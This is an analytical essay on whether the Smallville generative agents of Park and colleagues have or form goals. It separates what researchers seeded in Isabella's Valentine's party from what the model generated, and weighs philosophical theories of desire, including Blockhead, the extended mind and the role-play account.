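| Revision | A new plan from that moment on | What the new plan contains |
| Conversation | Turn-taking, with memories in each prompt | What each agent says and when to stop |

The right-hand column includes many details that no researcher decided, such as that Eddy would compose from 1 to 5, that he would take a break at 4, and that John would ask him about his work. If forming a goal only required a system to produce new directions for its own behaviour that no human had written, the Smallville agents would form goals throughout the day.

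The left-hand column matters because it shows what prompted each plan. Anna started planning because she wanted to see her brother and had to travel to do so. Eddy's agent gets a plan because the program prompts the model for one at the start of each day. Eddy's wish for more time influenced what the model wrote, but an agent whose summary mentioned no aims would still have received a full day of activities, from the morning routine to bedtime.

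## What was supplied and what was generated in the Valentine's party

Isabella's party is the best-known example of a Smallville agent pursuing an aim over two days and involving other agents in it. Humans wrote part of this story before the run began, so judging whether any agent formed a goal requires separating what they wrote from what the model added.

### The party from start to finish

Park and colleagues began the run by giving Isabella's agent an intent to plan a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 pm on 14 February. No other agent's memory contained anything about the party at that point.

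Isabella invited friends and customers when she saw them at the cafe or elsewhere. She gathered materials and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. Maria Lopez, a close friend and frequent customer, came in that afternoon and agreed to help decorate when Isabella asked her.

Maria's seed description includes a crush on Klaus. That night she asked him to go to the party with her, and he accepted. At 5 pm on Valentine's Day, five guests arrived at the cafe, including Maria and Klaus.

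The party could have failed at several points. Isabella's agent might not have acted on the intent, or might have done so without telling anyone. The guests might have forgotten the invitation, or remembered it and stayed home.

It is not entirely clear how Klaus ended up at the party. When the researchers interviewed his agent at the end of the run, it answered that Isabella had invited him and didn't mention Maria. Perhaps both of them invited him, or perhaps the model named the host because hosts usually invite the guests. If Isabella did invite him, he might have come even if Maria had never had a crush on him.

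Other agents suggested ideas to Isabella for the party, such as a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event. These didn't fit her interests or character, but she rarely said no. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause was instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. It seems to have made the agents overly polite and cooperative, which may also help explain why Maria agreed to decorate and why Klaus accepted her invitation. Because the agents agreed to almost everything, their agreement is weak evidence of what they wanted. Attendance is better evidence, and seven of the twelve agents who had heard about the party didn't attend.

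### How far the news travelled

At the end of the two days, the researchers asked each of the 25 agents whether it knew about the Valentine's Day party and who was running for mayor. Thirteen agents (52%) knew about the party, compared with only Isabella (4%) at the start. Eight (32%) knew about Sam Moore's candidacy, which only Sam had known about at the start.

The question about the party strongly suggests the answer, so an agent could have said yes without having heard about the party. For every yes, the researchers therefore searched the agent's memory stream for the conversation in which it had learned the news, and they found one in every case. This check was reasonable because the agents did sometimes invent acquaintances. Of 453 responses about whether they knew of one another, six had no basis in memory.

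This check shows that somebody had told the agent, but not that the agent had the details right. Isabella's agent had heard that Sam was running, but when asked about it, the agent added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed.

Park and colleagues don't describe a similar check on the agents that said no. Tom Moreno's agent had a record of hearing about the party, but in an interview it said it wasn't sure there was one. If the researchers counted any answers like this as a no, more than 13 agents had heard about the party.

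Five of the twelve invitees attended the party, a rate of 42%. They made up 21% of the 24 agents other than Isabella. The paper counts everyone who had heard about the party as invited.

News of Sam's campaign spread partly secondhand. Sam told Tom at the grocery store that he was running for mayor. He said he had been involved in local politics for years and wanted to bring new ideas. Later that day, Tom discussed Sam's chances with John Lin, who had heard the news from someone else.

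The paper doesn't explain why the party became more widely known than the campaign. Isabella may have had more occasion to mention it, since customers came to her and a host needs guests. She also had only two days. But this is guesswork, with only one party and one campaign to compare. Nobody had to do anything about Sam's candidacy during the run, so it tested only whether news would spread. The party also tested whether agents would act on the news at a particular place and time.

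The agents became much better acquainted during the run. Park and colleagues measured this by network density, the share of all possible pairs of agents in which each knows of the other. With V agents and E such pairs,

density = 2E / (V(V − 1))

The 25 agents form 300 possible pairs. The density of their social network rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs who knew each other to 222. Latoya Williams and Sam were one of the new pairs. They introduced themselves in the park, where she was taking photographs for a project, and when they met again he asked her how the project was going.

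At a density of 0.74, the average agent was mutually acquainted with about 18 of the other 24. Twelve agents hadn't heard about the party. If one of them had 18 acquaintances, at most 11 of those hadn't heard either, so at least seven knew. Evidently the news didn't pass automatically between acquaintances. An agent had to mention it, which depended on what the program retrieved for the conversation and what the model generated from it.

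### What the humans wrote

Park and colleagues write in their abstract that all this started from "a single user-specified notion", that one agent wanted to throw a party. In their fuller account, the user set two things, Isabella's intent to throw the party and Maria's crush on Klaus.

According to the abstract, agents asked each other out on dates to the party, but the only date the paper describes is Maria's with Klaus. The crush behind that date is significant because a human supplied it.

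Isabella's seeded intent also included a place, a date and hours for the party, so the five agents who arrived at the cafe at 5 pm didn't have to find a time that suited everyone. Isabella could pass the time on in her invitations, the program could store it in the guests' files, and the model could include it in their plans. It was still an achievement for the system to preserve the time through all these steps and get some of the guests there.

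The researchers also supplied less obvious conditions for the party. They built a cafe, had Isabella work there and wrote relationships into the agents' seed memories. None of this specified a party, but it made Isabella a good choice of host because she had a public venue and acquaintances in town.

Isabella's character probably helped too. An example description of her in the tutorial by Hu, Ren and colleagues says she is friendly, outgoing and hospitable and loves to make people feel welcome. That example describes her on the day of the party, so it isn't her seed. But if her seed contained similar traits, a language model could easily have continued the story with invitations.

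Park and colleagues print John Lin's seed in full, but they only paraphrase Isabella's. Its exact wording would affect how much credit the model deserves for the invitations. If the seed mentioned only the planned party, the model had to infer that someone should tell the guests, but if it also described Isabella as inviting people, it supplied that step. John's seed describes habits of this kind, so Isabella's could have too. According to the paper, the agent architecture initiated the spread of news about the party.

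### What the model added

By that account, the model generated most of the party's events. No human decided whom Isabella would invite, that Maria would help her decorate, or that Maria would ask Klaus to come. The researchers also didn't write the conversations or choose the five guests.

Isabella's decorating and her request to Maria served the aim in her seed, so if they are goals, they are instrumental ones.

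The researchers put a party in Isabella's file and a crush on Klaus in Maria's. As far as the paper reveals, nobody had written that the party would be a good chance for Maria to spend time with him. The model made that connection after Maria heard about the party, and she invited Klaus, which made Isabella's party a means to something Maria wanted. The idea is not original, since a model trained on a large amount of human writing will have encountered many stories in which someone asks a crush to a party.

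Isabella's agent had the party as an aim from the beginning, but going to it was a new aim for her guests. Maria had been given a reason to want company there. The paper mentions no such reason for Klaus, so his case is a better test of whether an agent can acquire a goal during the run. He may still have gone only because someone invited him and the model tends to write characters who politely accept invitations.

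Park and colleagues also think other agents' interests shaped Isabella's. After hearing many suggestions from others, her agent was asked whether she liked English literature. It replied that she was very interested in it and had been exploring ways to promote creativity in her community. No researcher had planned this interest, but the agent may have just been agreeing with the question.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

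Park and colleagues call the agents' social behaviour "emergent rather than pre-programmed", meaning that nobody scripted it. Joon Sung Park similarly says in the Stanford HAI article that the team designed nothing "at a societal level". He is right that no part of the program organised the guests, but the team did design individuals with friendships, a crush and a party to plan, and these affected the society.

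The philosopher Mark Bedau defines a more exact notion, weak emergence. A property of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from how the parts work and the conditions they are in, but only by simulating the system. The balance of a savings account after 30 years at a fixed interest rate is not weakly emergent, because one can find it with a formula, without calculating each year in turn.

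The researchers had to run the simulation to find out who would hear about the party and who would come, because no known formula predicts this from the 25 seeds. These outcomes are therefore good candidates for weak emergence. The starting time is not, because it was already stated in the seed.

Bedau's definition concerns the whole system, so it applies less naturally to what a single agent does, such as Maria inviting Klaus. The table leaves the last column open for such events.

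| Element of the party | Origin | Emergent in the paper's sense? | Weakly emergent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella's intent | Researchers | No | No |
| Place, date and hours | Researchers | No | No |
| Maria's crush on Klaus | Researchers | No | No |
| Isabella's invitations | Model, according to the paper | Yes | Event in one agent |
| Decorating and asking for help | Model | Yes | Event in one agent |
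| Maria's invitation to Klaus | Model, building on the crush | Yes | Event in one agent |
| Spread of the news to 12 others | Model and program | Yes | Probably |
| Which five guests came | Model and program | Yes | Probably |

Weak emergence is a fairly easy standard to meet in a simulation like this. The number of times Smallville's agents opened a refrigerator would probably meet it too, because one would have to run the simulation to find that number.

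Neither sort of emergence implies that anyone has a goal. A traffic jam can emerge from drivers who all want to get home, though none of them wants a jam. Similarly, nobody in Smallville was aiming for exactly 13 agents to know about the party or for exactly five to attend. Unlike a traffic jam, the party was described in advance in Isabella's file as something she intended to bring about, but the researchers had written that description.

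### What one run can show

The two-day run showed that a party of this kind could happen in Smallville, but one run can't show how often it would. If Isabella's party succeeded in only 10% of runs, the researchers could still have seen it succeed in their first, so a single success is compatible with a rather unreliable system.

The 25 agents can't be treated as 25 separate trials, because what one agent did depended on the others. If Maria had not come into the cafe on the 13th, Isabella might have decorated alone, and Maria might not have invited Klaus to the party. A small change early in the run could have affected several guests at once.

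Repeating the run with the same seeds would help estimate how often a seeded party succeeds. In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) later counted 8, 6 and 8 guests in three ordinary runs of a modified town, but none of their experimental conditions removed Isabella's aim.

One would also need runs without the seed to learn what it contributed. These runs would keep everything else in place, including Isabella's job, her friends and the date, and omit only the phrase about the party. One could then count how often she or anyone else organised one. The daily planning prompt gives the model the date, and an owner or employee of a cafe might well do something for Valentine's Day, so the model might have proposed a party without the seed.

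If parties were common in the unseeded runs, that would suggest the agents can come up with such an aim from a general description of who they are. If there were none in, say, 20 unseeded runs and a party in most of the seeded ones, it would be reasonable to credit the researchers with the aim and the agents with carrying it out. A third set of runs could keep the party but delete Maria's crush, to see whether she would still invite Klaus. Given what a single run cost, Park and colleagues understandably didn't do all this in 2023. But without such comparisons, the party is evidence of what agents can do with an aim once they have it, and little evidence of whether they would have come up with it themselves.

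## The view that the agents have and form goals

A goal can be a person's own even if someone else suggested it. If Anna's mother talks her into throwing a party, and Anna then books a room and calls her friends, Anna wants to throw a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use Isabella's party as their main example of a desire in a language agent. They treat the line about the party in Isabella's seed description as evidence for the desire, although the researchers wrote that line.

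They mostly discuss desires rather than goals, but the difference hardly matters here, since an agent that desires a party has a party as a goal. Their larger aim is to show that language agents may have wellbeing, because on some theories an individual's life goes better when its desires are satisfied.

In outline, their argument is:

1. An agent's file contains sentences about what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do.
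2. The program fixes how the model uses these sentences to choose the agent's actions, which gives each sentence its role.
3. According to most leading theories of mind, a state with the role of a desire is a desire, and likewise for beliefs and plans.
4. So the agents have beliefs, desires and plans.

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories and argue that Isabella has desires according to nearly all of them. If they are right, readers can accept this conclusion without first choosing a theory.

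### A desire as a representation

According to representationalism, to desire something is to have an internal representation of it with the right causal powers. For example, something in Anna's brain represents her being with her brother, and it helps get her onto the train. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give this theory special weight because, by an estimate they quote, most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of it for belief.

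Proponents of this view apply three conditions for beliefs and desires from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Beliefs and desires must have content that the world can match or fail to match, and they must have causal powers. The generalisations of everyday psychology must also be largely true of them, for example that people who want something tend to do what they believe will get it.

The line about the party in Isabella's file has content, since anyone can check whether there was a party at Hobbs Cafe on 14 February. It also has effects, because a prompt that includes it leads the model to write about invitations and decorations. Isabella's actions fit the everyday generalisation too, since a party needs guests and she invited some. Many representationalists think humans have an inner "language of thought", which researchers have to infer. In Smallville anyone can read the file, which Goldstein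 and Kirk-Giannini point out is in English.

A shopping list also seems to meet the first two conditions. The word "milk" has content and causes a shopper to pick up milk, but nobody thinks the list wants milk. Defenders of the view can answer that a desire belongs to the whole system that uses the text, and that a list on its own does nothing that everyday psychology could describe. The view then depends mainly on the third condition, for which the evidence is mixed. Tom's agent knew what it had to discuss at Isabella's party but wasn't sure there would be one. Still, Fodor only requires the generalisations to be largely true, and people have lapses too.

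### A desire as a pattern of dispositions

A disposition is a tendency that something can have without showing it. A sugar cube, for example, is soluble even in its wrapper. Dispositionalists hold that desires are dispositions. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

The condition about beliefs allows for mistakes. If Anna waits on platform 4 but her train leaves from platform 6, she still counts as wanting to see her brother, because her action would have worked if she had been right about the platform. Stalnaker similarly defines belief by how one would act to satisfy one's desires. So a dispositionalist has to look for beliefs and desires together, in the agent's behaviour as a whole.

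Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that Isabella's agent met and invited every resident of Smallville, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party. They conclude that the agent was disposed to bring about a successful party, given what it had observed.

Their account is partly wrong, since only half of the other agents ever heard about the party. The host Park and colleagues describe is closer to someone who mentions the party to people she runs into than to someone who seeks out every neighbour. That shows a weaker disposition, but her behaviour still tends to produce a party.

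It is harder to know what Isabella's agent would have done if something had gone wrong. If the cafe had flooded on the 13th, a person who wanted the party would have looked for another room or another date. Isabella's agent fetched tools when her shower leaked, so it could deal with a problem at home, but Park and colleagues report no obstacle to the party. A user could have created one by rewriting the status of objects in the cafe, which would have tested the disposition better than watching a party that met no obstacles.

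Some philosophers think that desires also direct attention, as when a hungry person notices bakeries. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that the Smallville agents consider their goals when deciding whether to attend to a new observation. This is true to the extent that the prompt used to decide whether an agent reacts starts with the agent's summary, which may mention goals. But memory retrieval itself does not prioritize memories that would help with a goal.

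### A desire as part of the best interpretation

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make its behaviour, including its speech, rational. The interpreter doesn't need to know how the system works inside. Someone watching a replay of the 13th in Smallville, without access to the files, would see Isabella talk to one customer after another, collect materials and decorate the cafe. These actions have little in common unless she wants to hold a party.

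This method can also explain why an agent doesn't do something. Three of the seven agents who heard about the party and stayed away said they had conflicts. One of them, Rajiv, said he was focusing on his upcoming show and didn't have time to make plans for Valentine's Day. His absence makes sense if he cared more about the show than the party, though his answer could also have been a polite excuse.

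Interpretationism needs some restriction, because otherwise one could say that a thermometer wants to display the right temperature. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett requires that talk of beliefs and desires explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer doesn't meet this condition, because the expansion of the liquid explains the reading well enough.

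Isabella's agent is an artefact too, and a programmer can explain how the line about the party gets into a prompt, but can't predict from that explanation what the model will write next. To predict that Isabella will ask Maria for help with the decorations, and not just about her chemistry test, the programmer would do well to read the line and consider what someone who wanted a party would do. But one could make the same prediction by considering what a novelist would write next about such a character. Bradley doubts that either the behaviour or the architecture of language agents supports the stronger reading, that they really have goals.

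### Theories that give a different answer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some theories don't support their conclusion. Psychofunctionalism defines beliefs and desires by the roles that an empirical theory of human cognition gives them, and a language agent may be too different internally from a human to have states with those roles. The hedonic theory of desire holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If Isabella's agent can't feel anything, it doesn't want a party on this theory. Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief, so an agent without experiences could be at most a borderline believer.

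Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply with two cases. The first is a person who acts purely out of duty and takes no pleasure in it. This is a good objection to the hedonic theory, but the dutiful person is still conscious, so the case doesn't show that a being without experiences could have desires. The second case, which is more relevant, is that if aliens contacted humanity, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. Readers who share this intuition should not rule out Isabella's desire merely because her agent may lack experiences. Those who think that wanting must feel like something will probably reject the argument here.

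### The novelist and the puppeteer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also raise a difficult case for their own view. In it, a novelist gives her characters a full set of beliefs and desires, then works out step by step what each would do and how their world would change. She is running a kind of simulation in her imagination, in which the characters' states play much the same roles as the sentences in Smallville. If the agent Isabella wants a party, it is hard to see why the novelist's characters don't want things too.

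Their tentative answer is that a system has beliefs and desires of its own only if its behaviour has an explanation that doesn't depend on another mind's thoughts about that very behaviour. A marionette could behave in very complex ways, but it fails this test because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement are part of the explanation for that movement. The novelist's characters fail it too. Isabella's agent seems to pass it with respect to the researchers, who thought of the party but, as far as the paper reveals, didn't think of having her ask Maria to help decorate.

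But the language model could also be a puppeteer. If the model has beliefs about what Isabella will do next, and these beliefs explain what she does, her agent fails the test. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. This is slightly awkward for Goldstein, because attributing more of a mind to the model makes Isabella's agent look more like its puppet.

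### From having goals to forming them

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue mainly that the agents have desires. One can extend their argument to the claim that the agents form new ones:

1. A sentence in an agent's file is a desire if it plays the role of a desire.
2. During the run, the model adds sentences that no human wrote.
3. Some of these new sentences play the role of a desire.
4. So the agents acquire desires that they didn't have at the start.

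Anyone who counts the seeded party plan as a desire has accepted the first premise, which concerns what a sentence does, regardless of who wrote it. The second premise is true, and the third has to be checked case by case.

Klaus's trip to the party is a good case because nothing in his seed mentioned the party, so something added to his file later presumably guided him there. A representationalist can point to a new sentence that guided him, and an interpretationist can say that a wish to attend best explains where he went. A dispositionalist would also want to know whether he would still have gone if the party had moved to another venue.

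The interviews in Park and colleagues' appendix contain another possible example of a goal. Klaus's agent says it is looking forward to exchanging tips with Ayesha Khan, a fellow student who is writing a thesis on Shakespeare's language. When asked how it would compliment her, it praises her idea of exchanging tips with Wolfgang over lunch. When asked whom it would like to spend time with, it names Ayesha and mentions the lunch again. The idea apparently came up in conversation during the run, and it appears in answers to three questions, which suggests a fairly stable disposition. But two of the questions named Ayesha and she was an obvious answer to the third, so the program could have retrieved the same few records each time. The paper doesn't report whether the lunch took place.

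Other changes are weaker evidence. Klaus, a sociology student who researches gentrification, mentions medication development and mathematical patterns in nature when asked what inspires him. These interests probably came from his neighbours. If he never acts on them, though, they affect only what he says, and a desire should also affect what he does.

The argument requires little for an agent to form a goal, as John's candidacy shows. If the stored text about his candidacy guided his behaviour, John acquired a desire during the simulation, even though a user supplied the idea. The argument therefore supports the claim that agents gain new goals, but does not establish whether they ever originate one.

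A person can also form a goal by examining what she already wants and deciding to want something else. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, treats this self-reflection as a requirement for personhood separate from having beliefs and goals, and knows of no work that has tested AI systems for it. The reflections in Smallville don't clearly meet this requirement. The model infers from the records that Klaus is dedicated to his research, but the program never prompts the model to consider whether he should be.

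In work with Levinstein, Goldstein has been more cautious. They give three reasons to doubt that current agents built on language models have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the agents' behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions rather than a unified set of goals.

The worry about memory doesn't apply to Smallville during the two-day run, because each agent keeps its file throughout. The worry about users applies more to Isabella's party than to Klaus's decision to attend it. His decision is more vulnerable to the worry about a patchwork, since the model's general agreeableness might explain why he went.

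### Otto's notebook

Isabella's supposed desire is a line in a text file, and one might object that a desire has to be in a mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, give the best-known argument that text outside a brain can be part of a mind. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address in the notebook. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address. We say that Inga believed the museum was at that address even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he looks it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

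In a reply to Clark and Chalmers, Gertler considers this the more contentious part of their case. The other part concerns processing, such as calculations done on a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses. The argument also needs a further step to cover desires, because Otto's entry is a belief. Suppose he writes that he wants to visit his sister on Sunday, forgets, reads the entry on Sunday morning and sets off. If the entry about the museum can be a belief, it would be odd to deny that the entry about his sister can be a desire.

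Clark and Chalmers list four features of the notebook that make it similar to memory. Isabella's file has some of them.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | Isabella's file |
|---|---|---|
| It is a constant in his life | Otto rarely acts without it when it would be relevant | The program searches it throughout the run |
| The information is easy to access | Otto looks it up | Only the top-ranked records reach the model |
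| He endorses it automatically | Otto trusts what he reads | The prompt presents records as facts |
| He endorsed it in the past, and it is there for that reason | Otto wrote it down himself | Arguably true of plans and reflections, but not of the seed |

The party lacks the fourth feature, because the researchers put it into Isabella's file and her agent had never endorsed it before. So the party, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example, fits the notebook argument less well than the plans that the model wrote later. Clark and Chalmers themselves doubt that the fourth feature is necessary, since a person might acquire a belief through tampering with their memory. If they are right to doubt it, the party can also count as a goal.

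Otto has a mind apart from his notebook. He already wants to see the exhibition, and the notebook only tells him where to go. Isabella's agent has no brain for its file to extend. The notebook argument therefore answers the objection that written text is the wrong sort of thing to be an attitude, but it doesn't show that the agent has any attitudes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need the theories of desire to show that.

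### An invitation that the program stores but does not retrieve

Four agents were interested in Isabella's party but made no plan to go. One of them might have had a record of the invitation in its file that the program left out of the prompt when the model planned that agent's Valentine's Day.

An agent's file can record an invitation without the agent wanting to go, since people remember invitations they don't want to accept. Suppose the file also contains a sentence saying that the agent would like to attend. Does the agent then want to go to the party?

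A desire can exist even when it has no effect. When Anna is asleep, she still wants to see her brother, and Clark and Chalmers compare Otto's entries to beliefs that a person holds without thinking about them. A single failure to retrieve a record isn't decisive either. Tom's agent failed to retrieve the record of hearing about the party in one interview, but it might have retrieved it if the question had been worded differently.

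A desire to attend a Valentine's Day party, however, should affect how an agent plans that day. If Otto read out his notebook entry about his sister whenever a friend asked about her, but never opened the notebook when deciding what to do on Sunday, he would say every week that he wanted to visit her without ever going.

None of the three theories clearly counts this as a desire to go. A dispositionalist would find a tendency to talk about going but no tendency to go. An interpretationist could explain everything the agent said and did by supposing it was being polite. A representationalist would find a sentence with the right content but without the influence on planning that a desire normally has.

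Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for a desire is having a suitable sentence in the memory stream. This view needs a small correction, because it should also require that the program reliably retrieves the sentence when it is relevant. The sentence about Isabella's party probably meets this condition, since it influenced both her conversations and how she spent the afternoon of the 13th.

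With this correction, an agent can want something more or less, depending on what else is in its file. A sentence about learning the piano might be retrieved every morning while the agent has only a few dozen records, but hardly ever once it has thousands. The agent would gradually have stopped wanting to learn the piano, even though the sentence was still in the file unchanged.

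## The view that the goals are only portrayed

Retrieving a sentence at the right moments would also help the program portray someone who wants something. Animators have portrayed wants by hand for about a century. To show that a dog wants a sausage, an animator draws him staring at it, glancing at the cook and creeping closer. Viewers understand what the dog wants, although there is no dog and the drawings don't want anything. On the view that the Smallville agents only portray goals, the program portrays Isabella as wanting her party in the same way, and nothing in it wants the party.

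### The illusion of life

The Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston used the phrase "the illusion of life" in the title of their book on animation. In the 1990s the computer scientist Joseph Bates argued that people who wanted to create believable software characters should learn from such animators, who knew how to make a character's feelings clear to an audience. Joon Sung Park told Stanford HAI that researchers had long wanted to simulate believable humanlike agents, but had given up about ten years earlier because it was too difficult. Language models made it look feasible again.

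This history suggests that the Smallville agents may only appear to have goals. The researchers set out to build agents that would seem to have them, and they used a model that had learned from many stories about people with goals.

The comparison with film is limited because the animator finishes the dog before anyone sees him, so the dog never has to respond to a cook who does something unexpected. Isabella's agent had to respond to customers whose lines no human had written. To keep up the illusion, the system had to work out what someone who wanted a party would do in each new situation. People who think the agents have real goals can ask what more having a goal requires.

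### John Lin's marriage

*Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* is Bradley's reply to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. One of his complaints is about Fodor's condition that the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of a system with beliefs and desires. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the AI consulting company OwnYourAI, Bradley thinks they argue this point too briefly. His example is the Smallville agent John Lin, who is married to Mei. Bradley finds John's behaviour odd for someone who believes he is married, and the agents' dialogue stilted. He considers it simpler to treat John as a fictional character than to credit him with real beliefs.

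The summary doesn't list the behaviour that Bradley finds odd, but Park and colleagues describe something similar. Mei often greeted her husband formally, asked politely about his day, and ended by telling him that it had been good talking to him as always, which is a way that couples with a 19-year-old child rarely talk to each other.

Believing that one is married involves many small dispositions. A married man normally expects his wife home at night, checks with her before accepting an invitation, and would be alarmed if she introduced herself. A story can convey a marriage with a few stock scenes because readers fill in the rest. If John's agent produces the stock scenes and little else, that favours the view that it only portrays a husband.

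However, formal conversation is fairly weak evidence. Park and colleagues attribute it to instruction tuning, and a man can speak formally to his wife while still believing that she is his wife. John also told Mei about their son's composition, as a husband might. It would be stronger evidence if he had planned his days as though he were unmarried. The objection also applies better to John's marriage than to Isabella's party, because inviting people and decorating a cafe are what everyday psychology would predict of a host.

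Bradley also worries about the party itself, as OwnYourAI describes it. Some philosophers, called virtual realists, hold that the things in a simulation are real digital objects, so the coffee machine at Hobbs Cafe could be a real virtual coffee machine. But a party seems to require guests with minds, who have come to celebrate or at least to be polite. If the five guests had no minds, there were only five figures in a cafe. So citing the party as something the agents really achieved assumes that they have minds, which is the question at issue.

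This worry counts more against the claim that Isabella's agent got what it wanted than against the claim that it wanted something. A goal can exist without being achieved. An explorer can want to find the fountain of youth although no such fountain exists, and the agent could likewise want a party that was impossible in Smallville. The difference between wanting something and getting it matters to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini because they are interested in whether an agent's desires are satisfied.

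### Blockhead

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on the role the program gives to a stored sentence. Bradley's strongest objection to this uses Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981.

Block asks us to suppose that programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in, say, an hour, and stored them all in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines and types the fourth. The judge could talk to it for an hour about chess or divorce without noticing anything wrong, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because it only looks up its replies.

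Bradley applies this to Smallville. The program sends text to the language model and receives text back, and it works the same way however the model produced that text. If someone replaced gpt-3.5-turbo with a Blockhead that gave the same output as gpt-3.5-turbo for every prompt, Isabella would still invite her customers and Maria would still help with the decorations. The program would still retrieve the sentence about the party and copy it into prompts, so the sentence would have the same role in the architecture. If the agent with a Blockhead inside has no desires, this role can't be enough to make a sentence a desire.

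One possible response is that the agent with the Blockhead inside does want a party. Interpretationists may have to say this, since they judge whether a system has beliefs and desires by how well these explain its behaviour. But Block invented his machine to show that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, so people who share his intuition will see this response as a reason to give up interpretationism.

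A better response is that language models are not Blockheads. The table would have to be absurdly large. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts that are 1,000 tokens long is

100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

Most possible prompts are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. A real model has to compute its answer to a prompt that nobody has written before, and the question is what kind of computation it does.

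Some evidence comes from an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or any description of the board. The model learned to continue games with legal moves, although there are too many possible games to memorise. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model therefore carried information about the board that was not stated directly in its input, so it was doing something quite unlike looking up a line in a table.

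This experiment gives us much more reason to think that a language model can represent a situation than that it can want anything. The Othello model produced legal moves, and a system can keep track of a board without caring who wins. Answering Bradley fully would require evidence that the model inside Isabella's agent represented the party as something to bring about. Park and colleagues couldn't have looked for this evidence, because only OpenAI could inspect the internals of the model they used.

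### Telling real minds from fictional ones

According to OwnYourAI, Bradley also criticizes Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's puppeteer test, which a system fails if another mind's thoughts about its behaviour explain what it does. He calls the test the Reality Requirement and argues that it either excludes too much or fails to help language agents.

Suppose a god planned everything Anna would do, and made her and her surroundings so that she would do it. The god's thoughts about her would then explain why she took the Saturday train, but Anna still seems to have wanted to see her brother. The same is true if she lives in a simulation whose creator foresaw her whole life. So a being with real desires can fail the test.

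If we keep the test anyway, the Smallville agents may fail it too, because designers wrote the agents' initial beliefs and desires. Isabella would then seem more like a character in a novel, which would weaken Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case.

They could reply that Anna's actions have two kinds of explanation. One cites the god's plan, and the other cites states of her own brain, without mentioning the god. A marionette's movements have no explanation of the second kind, so this reply distinguishes Anna from a puppet. It also distinguishes Isabella's agent from one, because the text in its file and the workings of the model explain why it invited a particular customer. But the reply may apply to too many things, since a clockwork bird's gears explain why it sings, whatever the clockmaker intended. Having its own inner workings distinguishes an agent from a puppet, but we would need a separate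 reason to think that those workings include desires.

### The model as a role-player

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds give a more general account, in which a language model that writes as though it wanted something is producing what a certain character would say, given the text so far. On this account, when the model writes that Isabella is looking forward to her party, the anticipation belongs to the character rather than the model.

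They illustrate this with the game of Twenty Questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, then asks it yes-or-no questions. When she gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits all its answers. If she regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. A human player would have had one object in mind from the start, but the chatbot has only the text of the conversation, which many objects fit.

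A bare chatbot's apparent goals could be like that object. If it says it has plans for the evening and we ask several times what they are, it may answer a concert, then a quiet night in, then dinner with friends. Isabella's agent is different because its file fixes some of the details. An interviewer who asks repeatedly where her party is should always hear Hobbs Cafe, as long as the program retrieves the record. Where the file contains nothing, the model can invent an answer, as it did when Isabella said that Sam would make an announcement the next day.

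The Smallville architecture gives a character a degree of consistency that the Twenty Questions player lacks. A novelist's notebook does this too. An author who has written down that the heroine has green eyes will not give her brown ones later, but nobody infers from this consistency that the heroine exists. Those who think Isabella's goal is only portrayed can likewise regard her file as a very detailed notebook.

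The opposing side can ask how portraying a goal so steadily differs from having one. Suppose a man pretends to look for his wallet when the bill arrives. He pats his jacket and looks under the table, as he would if he were really searching. But he avoids the pocket that holds the wallet, and he stops as soon as a friend pays. We can tell he is pretending because a different goal, keeping his money, explains when he searches and when he doesn't.

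An actor playing Hamlet has his own reasons for being on stage, and he stops seeking Hamlet's revenge when the play ends. Nothing in the record of Smallville suggests a second goal of this kind behind Isabella's behaviour. The agent went on decorating the cafe whether or not a researcher was watching. If a portrayal controls everything a system does for as long as it runs, and no other aim is at work, then the system is disposed to bring about what the character wants, which is a goal in the least demanding sense of the word.

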